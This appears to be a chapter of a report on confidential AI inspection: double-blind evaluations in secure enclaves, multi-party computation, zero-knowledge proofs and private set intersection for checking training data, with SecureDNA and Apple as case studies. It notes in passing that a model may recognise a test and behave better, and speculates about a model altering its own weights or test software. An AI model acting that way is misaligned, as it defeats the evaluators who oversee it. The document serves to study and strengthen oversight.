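In reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its own data during training, so the developer cannot commit to the data and its order at the start. Choi and colleagues' protection against invented histories does not cover this kind of training. The developer can still commit to each batch of data after generating it, but the inspector then has to check how the model produced that batch.

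Other records, such as customers' medical files or state secrets, belong to people who may not want the developer to keep them. Baker and colleagues suggest large customers could store their own records and produce them on request, while small customers could be exempt. They also suggest deleting data after a few days, which would protect privacy but make later testing impossible.

A developer might also claim to have lost the incriminating parts. The simplest rule is to treat any part the developer cannot open as false, but if an honest developer loses 0.1% of its parts to disk failures, a draw of 300 will include at least one lost part 26% of the time. Requiring backup copies would make such losses much rarer, and the inspector could then treat a missing part as seriously as a false one.

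## Running a hidden test on a hidden model

An inspector can test a finished model's capabilities without giving its developer the questions by running the test in a secure enclave that receives both the questions and the model's weights in encrypted form.

Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a commercial model in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the test "double-blind" because the inspector cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the smaller and cheaper models in Google's 2025 generation. The inspectors were AVERI, a non-profit research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks, supplied AVERI's questions. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated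 the exchange.

### From agreement to shutdown

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in their paper on the pilot. Once the two sides agree to a test, the developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the inspector gathers its questions and any scoring code. The inspector has to write this scoring code without seeing the model, so the developer can provide a mock model that accepts the same inputs and returns invented outputs.

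One side then starts an enclave on a cloud computer and pays for it. That side's only privilege in return is that it can switch the enclave off. The pilot ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Both chips ran in their protected modes.

Before sending anything secret, each side asks the enclave for an attestation, a signed report of the software it is running, and compares that software with what it expected. The enclave creates a new pair of keys when it starts and includes the public key in the report. Each side encrypts its connection with that key, so only the enclave that produced the report can read what arrives. Without the key in the report, an inspector could check a report from one machine and send its questions to another.

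Both sides upload their files and code, and each reviews the other's code. PySyft runs nothing until both approve. The enclave then gives the model the questions, releases the results to one or both sides, as the agreement specifies, and shuts down.

AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within its own working groups. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the Singapore institute ran its test after AVERI's and used private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google did not see either group's prompts or the model's responses to them.

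The paper gives no scores, so it is evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini's safety. An ordinary test would have exposed the AILuminate questions to the developer. If the protection held, no developer has a copy, and MLCommons could use the questions again on other models, although they no longer strictly belong to a reserve set because Gemini has processed them.

### Why hidden code may call only approved functions

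The two millionaires could both read the whole program before trusting it with their bank balances. A developer and an inspector often can't, because the code itself is secret. The code that runs a model shows how its layers fit together, and the inspector's scoring code may show what counts as a failure. But if one side approves code that it can't read, the code might copy that side's secrets out of the enclave.

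Trask and colleagues address this by restricting which operations the hidden code can use. A program that runs a neural network is built from simple operations available in public software libraries, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or finding the largest number in a list. The developer's secret is how it combines them. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive passages, while a checking program, syft-restrict, confirms that those passages call only functions on an approved list. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave or write it to a place from which other software would send it.

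Suppose a blacked-out passage calculates how strongly each word in a question relates to the others. It needs multiplication, addition and exponentials, which are all on the list. If the passage also contained a function that opens a network connection, the check would reject it before any question arrived. If none of the permitted functions can send data out, no combination of them can either. The inspector can therefore approve code it has not fully read, and can hide parts of its own scoring code under the same rule.

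The rule does not cover the results, which are supposed to leave. Using only approved arithmetic, hidden scoring code might produce a "score" that describes some feature of the model. How much it could reveal depends on the size of the result. A pass or fail carries one bit of information, and a score from 0 to 1,000 carries about ten. Full answers to 10,000 questions could carry several megabytes, which is tiny compared with the weights but might be enough to describe the architecture. So the two sides should agree on the form of the results as well as the list of functions.

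### What the inspectors had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of this design in several ways. Google runs Gemini with some in-house functions that are not in any public library. Replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much engineering work for the project, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

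The approved-function rule gave no protection for that part of the code, but other barriers remained. The model's server used a type of connection that only links programs on the same machine, and AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and responses. These precautions make an accidental leak unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a deliberate one than a full check of the code would have been.

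The inspectors also could not fully confirm what software the enclave was running, because they could not rebuild all of it and compare the fingerprints. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system along with the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can reproduce it exactly, and inspectors have to trust that the running system came from the published code.

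In the pilot, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report, so the inspectors depended partly on Google to confirm that a Google machine was running the right software. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, each participant does the checking, and nobody depends on a central service.

All of these shortcomings put the inspectors' questions at risk but not Google's weights, probably because AVERI had no way to insist on better terms. Trask and colleagues plan to return to these problems in later work. Even then, some trust will still be needed, because the lowest layers of software in the processor are closed and only the manufacturer can vouch for them. But those layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot alter them for one inspection.

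### When the developer owns the cloud

The cloud company and the chip maker could defeat an enclave by colluding, but this is less likely when the cloud company has no stake in the test. In the pilot, Google was the developer, owned the cloud, built the enclave's operating system and vouched for the result. Intel and Nvidia made the chips, but Google's services checked the report, so Google might not have needed their help to falsify it.

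The pilot still protected well against accidental leaks, because no readable copy of the questions reached Google's ordinary systems. It also made the questions much harder for a curious employee to obtain. Google as a whole could probably have obtained them by tampering with its own system, though nothing suggests that it tried. Doing so would probably have involved several people and might have left evidence. The pilot therefore protected the questions considerably better than a promise not to keep logs would have, but much less than the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests.

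Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated current secure enclaves. A developer that houses the machine has this access too, and can work unobserved for as long as it wants. It might learn the test questions, and if it also obtained the chip's signing key, it could produce attestations for tests that never took place. An inspector that suspects deliberate cheating should therefore not rely on an enclave in the developer's own data centre.

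Moving the test to another company's cloud removes the developer's physical access to the hardware, but the developer then has to trust its weights to a data centre it does not control, which may belong to a competitor. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this arrangement. The UK institute sent a test and Anthropic sent a model to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which used an Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor. Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestations.

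In that respect the early trial was better designed than the Gemini test, but neither side in it had anything secret to protect. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the test. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

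Under a treaty between rival states, both sides could guard the room that holds the machine. Each would rely on the guards to keep the other away from the hardware, and on the enclave to stop the machine's operator from reading the files.

Mistakes in the software around an enclave can also undo its protection, even if nobody touches the hardware. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, uses enclaves with AMD and Nvidia chips so that AI can summarise users' private messages on Meta's servers without Meta being able to read them. As in the Gemini test, the operator owns the machines and promises not to see what they process. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system and found 28 problems (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Eight were of high severity and could have let attackers get around the privacy protection. The paper on the Gemini test comes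 from the organisations that took part and describes no comparable outside review. An inspector should ask for one before risking a test set it can't replace.

### Other methods and what they cost

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists several established ways to study data that its owner wants to keep private, including enclaves, secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs. Three experiments with open models give an idea of the overhead. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) timed models on an H100 GPU with and without its protected mode, and under multi-party computation. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an enclave using only a general-purpose processor (CPU). In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) measured the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs.

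| Method | Does the developer see the questions? | Does the inspector see the model? | Whom or what they have to trust | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Yes | No | The developer | None |
| Inspector receives the weights | No | Yes | The inspector | None |
| Neutral host runs the test | No | No | The host | None for computing |
| Enclave with a GPU | No | No | Chip makers, enclave software, whoever holds the machine | About 1% more time |
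| Enclave with a CPU | No | No | The same | 2.2 times an ordinary CPU, 48 times a GPU |
| Multi-party computation | No | Architecture only | Usually, that both sides follow the protocol | About 230 times as long |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Usually yes | Architecture only | The cryptography | 46 minutes to prove one word fragment from a tiny model |
| Tamper-resistant chips | No | No | The design and the supply chain | Unknown |

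Rajore and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and measured 0.0530 seconds per test item on the ordinary chip and 0.0535 seconds in the protected mode used for enclaves. The added computing time is therefore a minor concern for any model that fits on one such chip.

Schnabl and colleagues' enclave ran on Amazon's cloud, which then offered this kind of protection only for CPUs. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversation. The enclave cost \$5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), an ordinary CPU \$2.61 and a GPU \$0.12. The paper's summary lists the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the second figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. At the paper's prices, the enclave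 costs 48 times as much as the GPU.

Even that would be affordable for many tests. A test of 10,000 questions with 200-token answers would cost about \$116 on the enclave and about \$2.40 on the GPU. Speed is a bigger problem, since a single enclave would take nearly 13 days and the GPU less than three hours. Compressing the model to fit the enclave also changed what the inspector was testing. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU.

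The design lets users confirm that they are talking to the model that the inspector tested, a feature the Gemini paper lacks. After the test, the enclave signs a record that links the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions to the result, and publishes it in a public log. When somebody later uses the model, another enclave checks that the weights match the fingerprint in the log and attaches a signed statement to each answer. If the developer had to compress the model first, an enclave can also certify that the small version came from the large one, though it can't show that the two behave alike.

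Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If two enclaves each have an independent 10% chance of a flaw that the developer can exploit, there is a 1% chance that both are flawed, which the developer would need to forge matching results. There is a 19% chance that at least one is flawed, which is enough to read the questions. An inspector with irreplaceable questions might therefore prefer a single enclave and accept more doubt about the result.

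**Multi-party computation** lets two sides calculate with numbers that neither can see, without special hardware. Suppose the inspector has a number $x$ from a question, the developer has a weight $w$, and running the model requires multiplying them. Each side randomly splits its number into two shares that add up to it and gives one share to the other side. A single share looks like a random number. To add two hidden numbers, each side adds the shares it holds.

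Multiplication is harder. The two sides need shares of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and of their product $c$, which they can prepare in advance so that neither knows any of the three. They then reveal $d=x-a$ and $e=w-b$ to each other, which gives nothing away because $a$ and $b$ are random. From these and its own shares, each side can calculate a share of

$$xw = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e.$$

For example, let $x=5$ and $w=7$, and keep only the last two digits of every number. If $a=38$ and $b=64$, then $c=32$, $d=67$ and $e=43$. The right-hand side is $32+4288+1634+2881=8835$, which ends in 35, the correct product. Practical systems use faster variants, but the two sides must still exchange messages throughout the calculation. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each word.

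In Rajore and colleagues' experiment, a test with 5,153 items would have taken under five minutes in the enclave and almost 18 hours with multi-party computation. The two machines running the multi-party computation would have exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes to send the model and the test to an enclave. The model only had to supply the last word of each passage, so long answers would take far more time and traffic.

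The fastest systems also assume that both sides follow the protocol, but a developer under inspection may have reason not to. Stronger versions drop this assumption. The inspector would still need a commitment to the weights, because the method alone does not show that the developer entered the right model.

With a **zero-knowledge proof**, the developer runs the model itself and proves that the answers came from weights with a certain fingerprint. The inspector needs no trusted hardware and never sees the weights. In South and colleagues' system, the test inputs are public. They also discuss private benchmarks, for which the proof would hide the inputs and outputs from the public, but the developer would still need the questions to construct the proof. The method therefore suits questions that the inspector does not need to reuse, such as a set drawn after the developer has committed to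 its model.

The method also requires a lot of computing and storage. The largest language model in the experiments had about 250,000 parameters, roughly 1/32,000 as many as the model that Schnabl and colleagues tested. Each token of its answer needed a separate proof, so a 200-token answer would have taken more than six days of computing, although many machines could share the work. The developer also needed a 219-gigabyte file to make the proofs. Checking a proof took under three seconds. These figures date from 2024, and a more specialised system would probably be faster, since this software was built to handle almost any type of model.

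To reduce the delay, South and colleagues suggest that the model answer immediately and the developer prove the answer later, perhaps only if somebody challenges it. An inspector could use such challenges to check that the public is getting the same model the inspector tested, sending only ordinary requests and keeping its secret questions for the enclave.

**Tamper-resistant chips.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes future hardware to deal with the enclave's main weakness, the developer's physical access. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor between it and the outside world. The second processor would encrypt whatever left the enclosure and sign statements about what the chip had done. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the chip's secrets, including its signing key, and could also destroy the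 chip. With these protections, the chip could stay in the developer's data centre during a test.

The design would be public so that rival states could check it for flaws, and those states would also have to monitor the factories. The second processor could test a model at intervals during training and stop the training if the model's score passed a limit. According to the proposal, several technical problems remain, and early versions may have to compromise on security. A state that can take apart as many chips as it wants is much harder to resist than an ordinary thief. Inspectors can't plan on this hardware yet, but for tests on a developer's own premises it would be a much better basis for trust than today's enclaves.

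For now, a neutral host with a GPU enclave is probably the best choice for most secret tests. The host keeps the developer away from the machine, and the enclave keeps the host from reading the files. Multi-party computation may suit small models, or cases where the inspector and developer can't agree on any chip or host.

### What stays exposed

A model has to read a question to answer it, so the question has to be decrypted inside the enclave. The model can't retain the questions afterward if the enclave erases everything when it shuts down and the developer gets back no altered copy of the weights. Schnabl and colleagues start each user's session in a new enclave with empty memory for the same reason.

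A model running in an enclave can still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Hiding the questions prevents the developer from preparing the model for them specifically, but the developer can still prepare it for tests in general.

A person or a program also has to grade the answers. A multiple-choice test is simple to grade, because the enclave can hold the answer key and release only the total score. Judging whether a long answer about explosives is dangerous is much harder. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, AILuminate normally records a model's responses and uses separate evaluator models to decide which break its guidelines. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses. The full responses left the enclave in this test, although Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows only overall results leaving it.

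AVERI could therefore judge difficult cases, and investigate strange ones, more carefully than an automatic grader. But this also means more people and computers could leak the test. The responses often repeat or imply the questions, so the inspector has to guard them just as carefully. If it sends them to another company's model for grading through an ordinary interface, that company receives the test. Using the tested developer's own model as the grader would reveal the test to the developer, which the enclave was meant to prevent.

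The responses may also reveal information about the developer's model. South and colleagues mention that outsiders can train a copycat model on published outputs. A few thousand answers to safety questions would be a poor basis for a copy, but a developer might reasonably object to a much larger or more varied test. The developer may also want to know that the hidden questions stay within the agreed subject, which requires further safeguards.

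Putting a grader model inside the enclave would keep both the answers and the grading rules secret. The grader would have to share the machine's memory with the model under test or run after it, and the developer would have to approve the grader's code. Neither side could examine individual responses, so an error in the grader might go unnoticed. One compromise is to release a small random sample of responses to the inspector's staff and only a total for the rest.

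Larger models may not fit on one chip. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes, so holding its weights would take at least 13 chips like the one in the pilot. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many machines as the next step. The report on the 2024 trial warned that such clusters could leak details of a model through the timing of messages between chips, even if the messages are unreadable.

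Trask and colleagues also speculate about testing models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if a model tried to change its own weights or the test software, the enclave would no longer match its attestation and would halt at once. The attestation in their paper can't detect such changes by itself, because it measures each layer of software only as it loads. They warn elsewhere that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had sent its report. To catch a model that did the same, the enclave would have to keep measuring itself throughout the test, with a program that the model could not reach.

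## Checking training data against a secret list

An inspector may want to know what data a model was trained on as well as what the model can do. The rules might forbid training on certain biological sequences or on stolen files, or the inspector might suspect that its own test questions have leaked into the training data. In each case, the inspector has a list of items to look for in the developer's huge dataset, but the inspector doesn't want to reveal the list and the developer doesn't want to reveal the data.

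The harm from showing the developer the list depends on what is on it. A list of leaked test questions would give the developer a copy of the test. With a list of stolen files, the developer could delete the ones the inspector can recognise and keep the rest. With a list of dangerous sequences, the developer could remove them, as the rule requires, but could also keep close relatives that the inspector has not listed, or reword documents so that they no longer match. Anyone who stole a list of dangerous sequences would also have a guide to the most dangerous material.

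### Why hashes do not hide a list

If the inspector gives the developer a fingerprint, or hash, of each item instead of the item itself, the developer can hash every document it has and look for matches. The matches would show it which stolen files to delete before the inspection. Short items are even less safe, because anyone can hash guesses until one matches.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes hashing for a related purpose, publishing an exam on a dangerous subject without publishing the answers. Specialists write questions with short, exact answers, such as the name of a chemical, and hash the answers. Each specialist then answers the others' questions and hashes those answers too. The organiser keeps only the questions on which enough hashes match, without reading any answers. A developer can then mark its own model's exam by hashing the model's answers and comparing them with the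 published hashes.

To slow down guessing, Bricman suggests a hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. The specialists also mix each question into the hash of its answer, so an attacker has to start again for every question.

Suppose the answer is a chemical and the attacker has a list of 100,000 names. One core would need 100,000 minutes, or 69 days, to try them all, but 1,000 rented cores would need only 100 minutes. The 1,000 cores would take two weeks to work through an exam of 200 questions. Bricman warns that a language model could rank the guesses by how likely they are. If the right answer were always among the model's first 100 guesses, a single core could find all 200 answers in the same two weeks.

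Bricman argues that the hashes only have to make guessing harder than getting the knowledge in other ways, and that anyone whose model needs few guesses arguably had some of the knowledge already. That is reasonable for exam answers, but it does not help an inspector searching training data, who is worried about the developers that already have the material. Slow hashing would also be impractical there, because an honest developer has to hash everything too. Hashing a billion documents at a minute each would take one core 1,900 years.

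### Private set intersection

A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two parties find out which items their lists share. They learn nothing else about each other's lists except their length. One common version works like a box that each party locks with its own padlock, in either order.

Suppose the inspector's list is pear, plum and fig, and the developer's data consist of plum, lemon and lime. A public rule turns each word into a number. The inspector's secret key is 3 and the developer's is 5. To apply a key, its owner raises a number to the power of the key, divides the result by 107 and keeps the remainder.

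| Owner | Item | Number | After the owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Pear | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| Inspector | Plum | 3 | 27 | 100 |
| Inspector | Fig | 5 | 18 | 55 |
| Developer | Plum | 3 | 29 | 100 |
| Developer | Lemon | 6 | 72 | 32 |
| Developer | Lime | 10 | 62 | 39 |

The inspector sends 8, 27 and 18. The developer applies its own key to them and returns 26, 100 and 55 in the same order. The developer also encrypts its items with its key and sends the results, 29, 72 and 62. The inspector applies its own key to these and gets 100, 32 and 39. Plum becomes 100 on both sides because the order of the keys makes no difference, as $(x^3)^5=(x^5)^3$.

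The inspector sees that 100 was the second number to come back, so the shared item is plum. The inspector cannot tell what 32 and 39 stand for. The developer has seen only 8, 27 and 18, and does not learn whether anything matched. With numbers this small, either side could find the other's key by trying every possible key, so real systems use numbers of about 77 digits.

To release only a count, the developer shuffles the three numbers before returning them. The inspector still finds one match but does not know which item it was. This gives the developer more privacy but makes the match harder to investigate. Shuffling protects the developer only if the inspector cannot repeat the check at will, because a check with a one-item list shows whether that item is present. A developer who sees the count can also learn from repeated checks. Bricman points out that somebody who changes one answer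 and sees the count fall knows that the old answer was right.

### SecureDNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. They want to refuse orders for parts of dangerous viruses, but customers' orders are trade secrets and a public list of hazards would help people evade the check. SecureDNA, a free screening service launched in late 2022, keeps both the orders and the list secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

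The company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, which SecureDNA compares with pieces from known hazards. Ordinary hashes would not hide pieces this short, so SecureDNA hashes them with a secret key. A separate keyserver applies the key, which neither the company nor the database holds.

In the fruit example, the company wants to check plum, whose number is 3. It disguises the number with its own random key, 5, and sends the result, 29, to the keyserver. The keyserver applies the secret key, 3, and returns 100. The company then undoes its own key and gets 27, which is plum's number on the inspector's locked list. The keyserver never receives plum's original number or its locked number. The company sends 27 to the database, which holds only locked entries and reports a match.

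A thief who stole the secret key could test guesses freely, so SecureDNA splits the key among several keyservers. With five servers and a threshold of three, any three can apply the key together, but two servers' shares reveal nothing about it. The servers replace their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements. A company needs the keyservers' help to test each guess, and they limit how many requests they answer.

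The company learns about any match, because it has to refuse the order. The database's operators learn which locked entries matched, but not what they are. In principle nobody has to know the whole list, since scientists can add hazards without showing them to the people who run the service. But when Baum and colleagues wrote, every hazard on the list was already public.

In a test on 67 million base pairs (letters of DNA) from real orders in the United States, Europe and China, the system would have refused 0.41% of the genes. Every one of those was closely related to a listed hazard.

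The design depends on the company wanting to avoid making hazards, since a company that doesn't can skip the check. An inspector cannot assume that a developer has similarly good intentions. The limit on requests also has to withstand an attacker. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found no fault in the cryptography, but found that the servers could not reliably verify which company was contacting them. An attacker could therefore have got around the limit in some circumstances. A later version of the software fixed this.

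Sherman and colleagues consider the secrecy of the list an important goal, although SecureDNA's team told them it was not very important because most known hazards are described in public documents. The list also shows which variants of a hazard the system recognises, which would help someone trying to evade screening. SecureDNA regularly changes the variants, but it cannot change the original hazards.

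### Apple's blinded list

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to check photographs uploaded to iCloud against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) promised that users would learn nothing about the list and that Apple would learn nothing about photographs that did not match it. The design resembles an inspection more than SecureDNA does, because it treats the owner of the data as a possible opponent.

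*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the mathematics. Apple has a secret number $\alpha$. A public function $H$ turns each photograph into a point on an elliptic curve, where it is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible to recover the number from the original point and the result. For each listed image $x$, Apple puts the point $P=\alpha H(x)$ on every phone, along with a public point $G$ and $L=\alpha G$.

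When the user uploads a photograph $y$, the phone uses it to look up one entry $P$ in the list. It then picks random numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and calculates

$$Q=\beta H(y)+\gamma G,\qquad S=\beta P+\gamma L.$$

The phone encrypts a small record about the photograph with a key made from $S$, and sends the record and $Q$ to Apple. Apple multiplies $Q$ by its secret number:

$$\alpha Q=\beta\,\alpha H(y)+\gamma L.$$

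If $y$ is the listed image, $\alpha H(y)$ equals $P$, so $\alpha Q=S$ and Apple has the key. Otherwise, Apple gets a useless number. The full design looks up two entries for each photograph in the same way. The phone does the same work in both cases and never learns the result.

A second layer of encryption would keep Apple from seeing a low-resolution copy of any photograph until an account had enough matches. Each match would give Apple one share of the key to that layer. In its security review, Apple (2021) expected to set the threshold at 30 matches. Phones would also send some dummy matches so that Apple could not count the real ones below the threshold.

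Bhowmick and colleagues explain that the phone must not learn the result because a user who knew the number of matches could add trial photographs, see whether the number changed, and so discover what was on the list. Apple also had to persuade users that the list contained only what it was supposed to. It planned to accept only entries supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions, to publish a fingerprint of the whole list, and to have staff review matches before reporting anyone.

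Apple never launched the system. A campaign group dates the decision to abandon it to December 2022. Apple (2023) told the group that it had concluded the system would endanger users' security and privacy, and asked how users could be sure that nobody had redirected such a tool to search for political or religious material. A developer could ask the same about an inspector's secret list.

### Near-copies and paraphrases

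An ordinary hash changes completely if one character of the item changes. Apple therefore used a looser fingerprint, which stays the same when somebody crops a photograph slightly or removes its colour. SecureDNA uses exact matching but adds likely variants to the list in advance and deletes pieces that also occur in harmless genes.

Listing variants is practical for DNA because DNA has only four letters. A piece of 42 letters has 126 variants that differ in one place. But an eight-word phrase with five acceptable choices for each word has 390,625 versions, and a paraphrase or translation of a test question may not share a single phrase with the original.

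A language model could judge whether two passages mean the same thing, but it would have to read both, and private set intersection gives it only encrypted numbers. The inspector could instead run the model in a secure enclave that receives both the list and the training data. This would catch many more reworded passages, but a developer who broke into the enclave would get the whole list.

### Trial data and missing data

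A limit on queries works for SecureDNA because the amount of DNA ordered worldwide is limited. It would be much weaker for AI training, where an honest check of a billion documents takes at least a billion queries. A developer could add 10,000 guesses about what is on the secret list and increase the total by only 0.001%. Apple's method protects the list better because the owner of the data never sees which items match.

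The developer will still learn something if the inspector announces a violation, and repeated verdicts would let the developer narrow down which items matched. The inspector should therefore accept only one submission per training run and refuse to check revised versions.

A dishonest developer could also leave the banned documents out of the comparison, which is the main threat for an inspection. Apple's protocol doesn't prevent this. Bhowmick and colleagues say that a malicious user can always withhold data, and they do not promise a correct result in that case.

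The developer must first commit to its training record, so that the inspector can compare the list with the committed data. Random checks would be a poor way to confirm that the record is complete. If the developer left out 1,000 banned documents from a billion, the inspector would need about three million random checks for a 95% chance of noticing. The developer would instead have to prove that it had included every document, which would take an enormous amount of computing with today's zero-knowledge proofs.

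An enclave could do this more efficiently. It would read the committed data, check that it matched the fingerprint, and carry out the developer's side of the private set intersection. The inspector's list would enter the enclave only in locked form, so a developer who broke in could falsify the result but could not read the list. This seems the safest arrangement for a list that the inspector cannot replace, although it cannot recognise paraphrases. The inspector would still need other checks, such as repeating parts of the training, to confirm that the developer had not used undeclared data.

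### What has been tried on AI training data

The best-documented search of this size did not use private set intersection. LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for training image models, withdrew its collection of 5.8 billion image links in 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child abuse material. Child-protection organisations then gave LAION 16.2 million hashes of known images and links (LAION, 2024). LAION compared these hashes, and some from the Stanford researcher, with those it had already calculated for its dataset, and removed 2,236 matching links.

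The organisations gave LAION ordinary hashes, so LAION could have tested any image against their lists. That was acceptable because LAION was cooperating, but it would not be safe with a developer that wanted to keep the material. LAION also had to protect the results from the public, because people could have found the removed links by comparing the old dataset with the new one. Looser filters removed about 65 million other entries, so only about one removed entry in 29,000 was a match.

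Amazon, which scans public web data before training models on it, reported far more matches. The scan compared hashes with a database of known abuse material, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, which cited a Bloomberg report. Amazon (2026) stated in a letter to a US senator that the scan had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025. Human reviewers confirmed only 4,376 of them and found that the other 99.60% were false alarms. Amazon did not explain the errors in the letter, but an overly loose matching rule is a likely cause.

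If a private protocol had released only the count, an inspector would have seen more than a million apparent violations and had no way to know that about 249 in every 250 were false. The rules for a private check should therefore let a neutral reviewer open a sample of the matches. Even a very accurate fingerprint produces false matches at this scale. Apple's produced three in a test on 100 million harmless photographs, and at that rate a search of 5.8 billion images would produce about 170. An inspector using a threshold of 30 matches would then accuse every developer with a dataset that large.

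Litigants have used legal agreements instead of cryptography. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) set rules for inspecting training data.

Matching ordinary hashes is the only part of the method with a clear record at the scale of an AI training set. SecureDNA has shown that matching can hide both sides' data, but its published test covered 67 million base pairs, while a large language model may train on trillions of words. Apple never deployed its method for hiding the results. No one appears to have tried a private search for paraphrases, or a private search tied to a commitment, at the scale of a training set.

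Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. SecureDNA's software processes about 1,100 base pairs per second on each processor core. If it handled words at the same speed, 10,000 cores could prepare ten trillion words in about 11 days. Each keyserver operator would need nearly 900 small machines to finish its share in a month. These figures are rough because DNA and text need different numbers of comparisons, but a large AI company could afford that much computing.

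The number of reworded documents such a search would miss is much less certain. Researchers could measure this by planting known documents and paraphrases of them in an open dataset, without putting any real list or private data at risk.

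## How a developer can accept a test it may not see

A developer that runs a hidden test on its model, or checks its data against a secret list, has to take the contents on trust. Suppose it has agreed to 1,000 questions about chemical weapons. Twenty of them could instead be designed to extract the model's confidential instructions or customers' messages from its training data, or to reveal an ability that a competitor would like to know about. The simplest way to rule this out is to read the questions, but the developer could then prepare the model for them.

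In an ordinary test, the developer can see the questions as they arrive, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it may not need to. Developers want to know that the inspector is keeping to the agreed limits and storing whatever it learns securely. The limits matter especially when the developer has promised not to punish testers for breaking its usual terms of use, since that promise covers only the agreed activities. A secure enclave protects the questions by blocking the developer's view, so the developer needs another source of assurance about the limits and storage.

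Baker and colleagues raise this problem in a footnote and offer three answers. The test's output can be kept so small that it could leak almost no secrets. The program that runs the test, which both sides have approved, can restrict what the test may do, for example by letting it run the model but not read individual weights at will. Or the inspector can show the developer more of the test, though this makes it easier for the developer to cheat.

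### Limiting what a test can do and report

A single pass-or-fail result contains too little information to leak a customer's message, but it can reveal something the inspector had no right to ask about, such as whether the developer trained the model on a particular company's files. Several results together can reveal more, so the developer needs a limit on the number of tests and on the size of each result.

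An inspector that sees only a verdict can't read a strange answer and work out what went wrong. It might mistake a model that ignores the questions for a safe one, as Anthropic's staff did with a test for social bias. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff read and graded the responses themselves, so Google got little of the protection that showing only a verdict would give.

Besides restricting hidden code to approved functions, the approved program can set other limits. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an occasional exam for language models with public rules and secret questions. Its sample rules limit each question to 12,000 characters, each answer to 1,000 characters and computing time to 30 seconds.

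Publishing such limits reveals little to a dishonest developer, but the limits rule out some useful tests. Scher and Thiergart point out that effective testing may require training the model further or examining its internals. It would then be complicated to specify which code the two sides approve and what the inspector may learn from it. Baker and colleagues likewise expect secrets to be easier to protect with fixed tests than with a human tester who chooses each question after seeing the last answer.

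### Publishing a specification

An inspector can publish a description of its questions while keeping the questions secret. *AILuminate* (2025) describes the safety benchmark that supplied AVERI's prompts. The benchmark has a separate written standard that lists the hazards and types of user the prompts cover and defines which responses count as violations. A developer can therefore know, without seeing any of the prompts, that its model will be asked about weapons or self-harm.

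The inspector tells the developer the subject of the test. This does no harm if the developer responds by making the model safer across the whole subject, but a narrow description encourages the developer to prepare the model only for what it covers. Cruz and Aji would keep even the types of task secret, so that developers have to prepare their models broadly. A developer worried about its trade secrets would probably reject that, because it needs the inspector to state the subject in writing.

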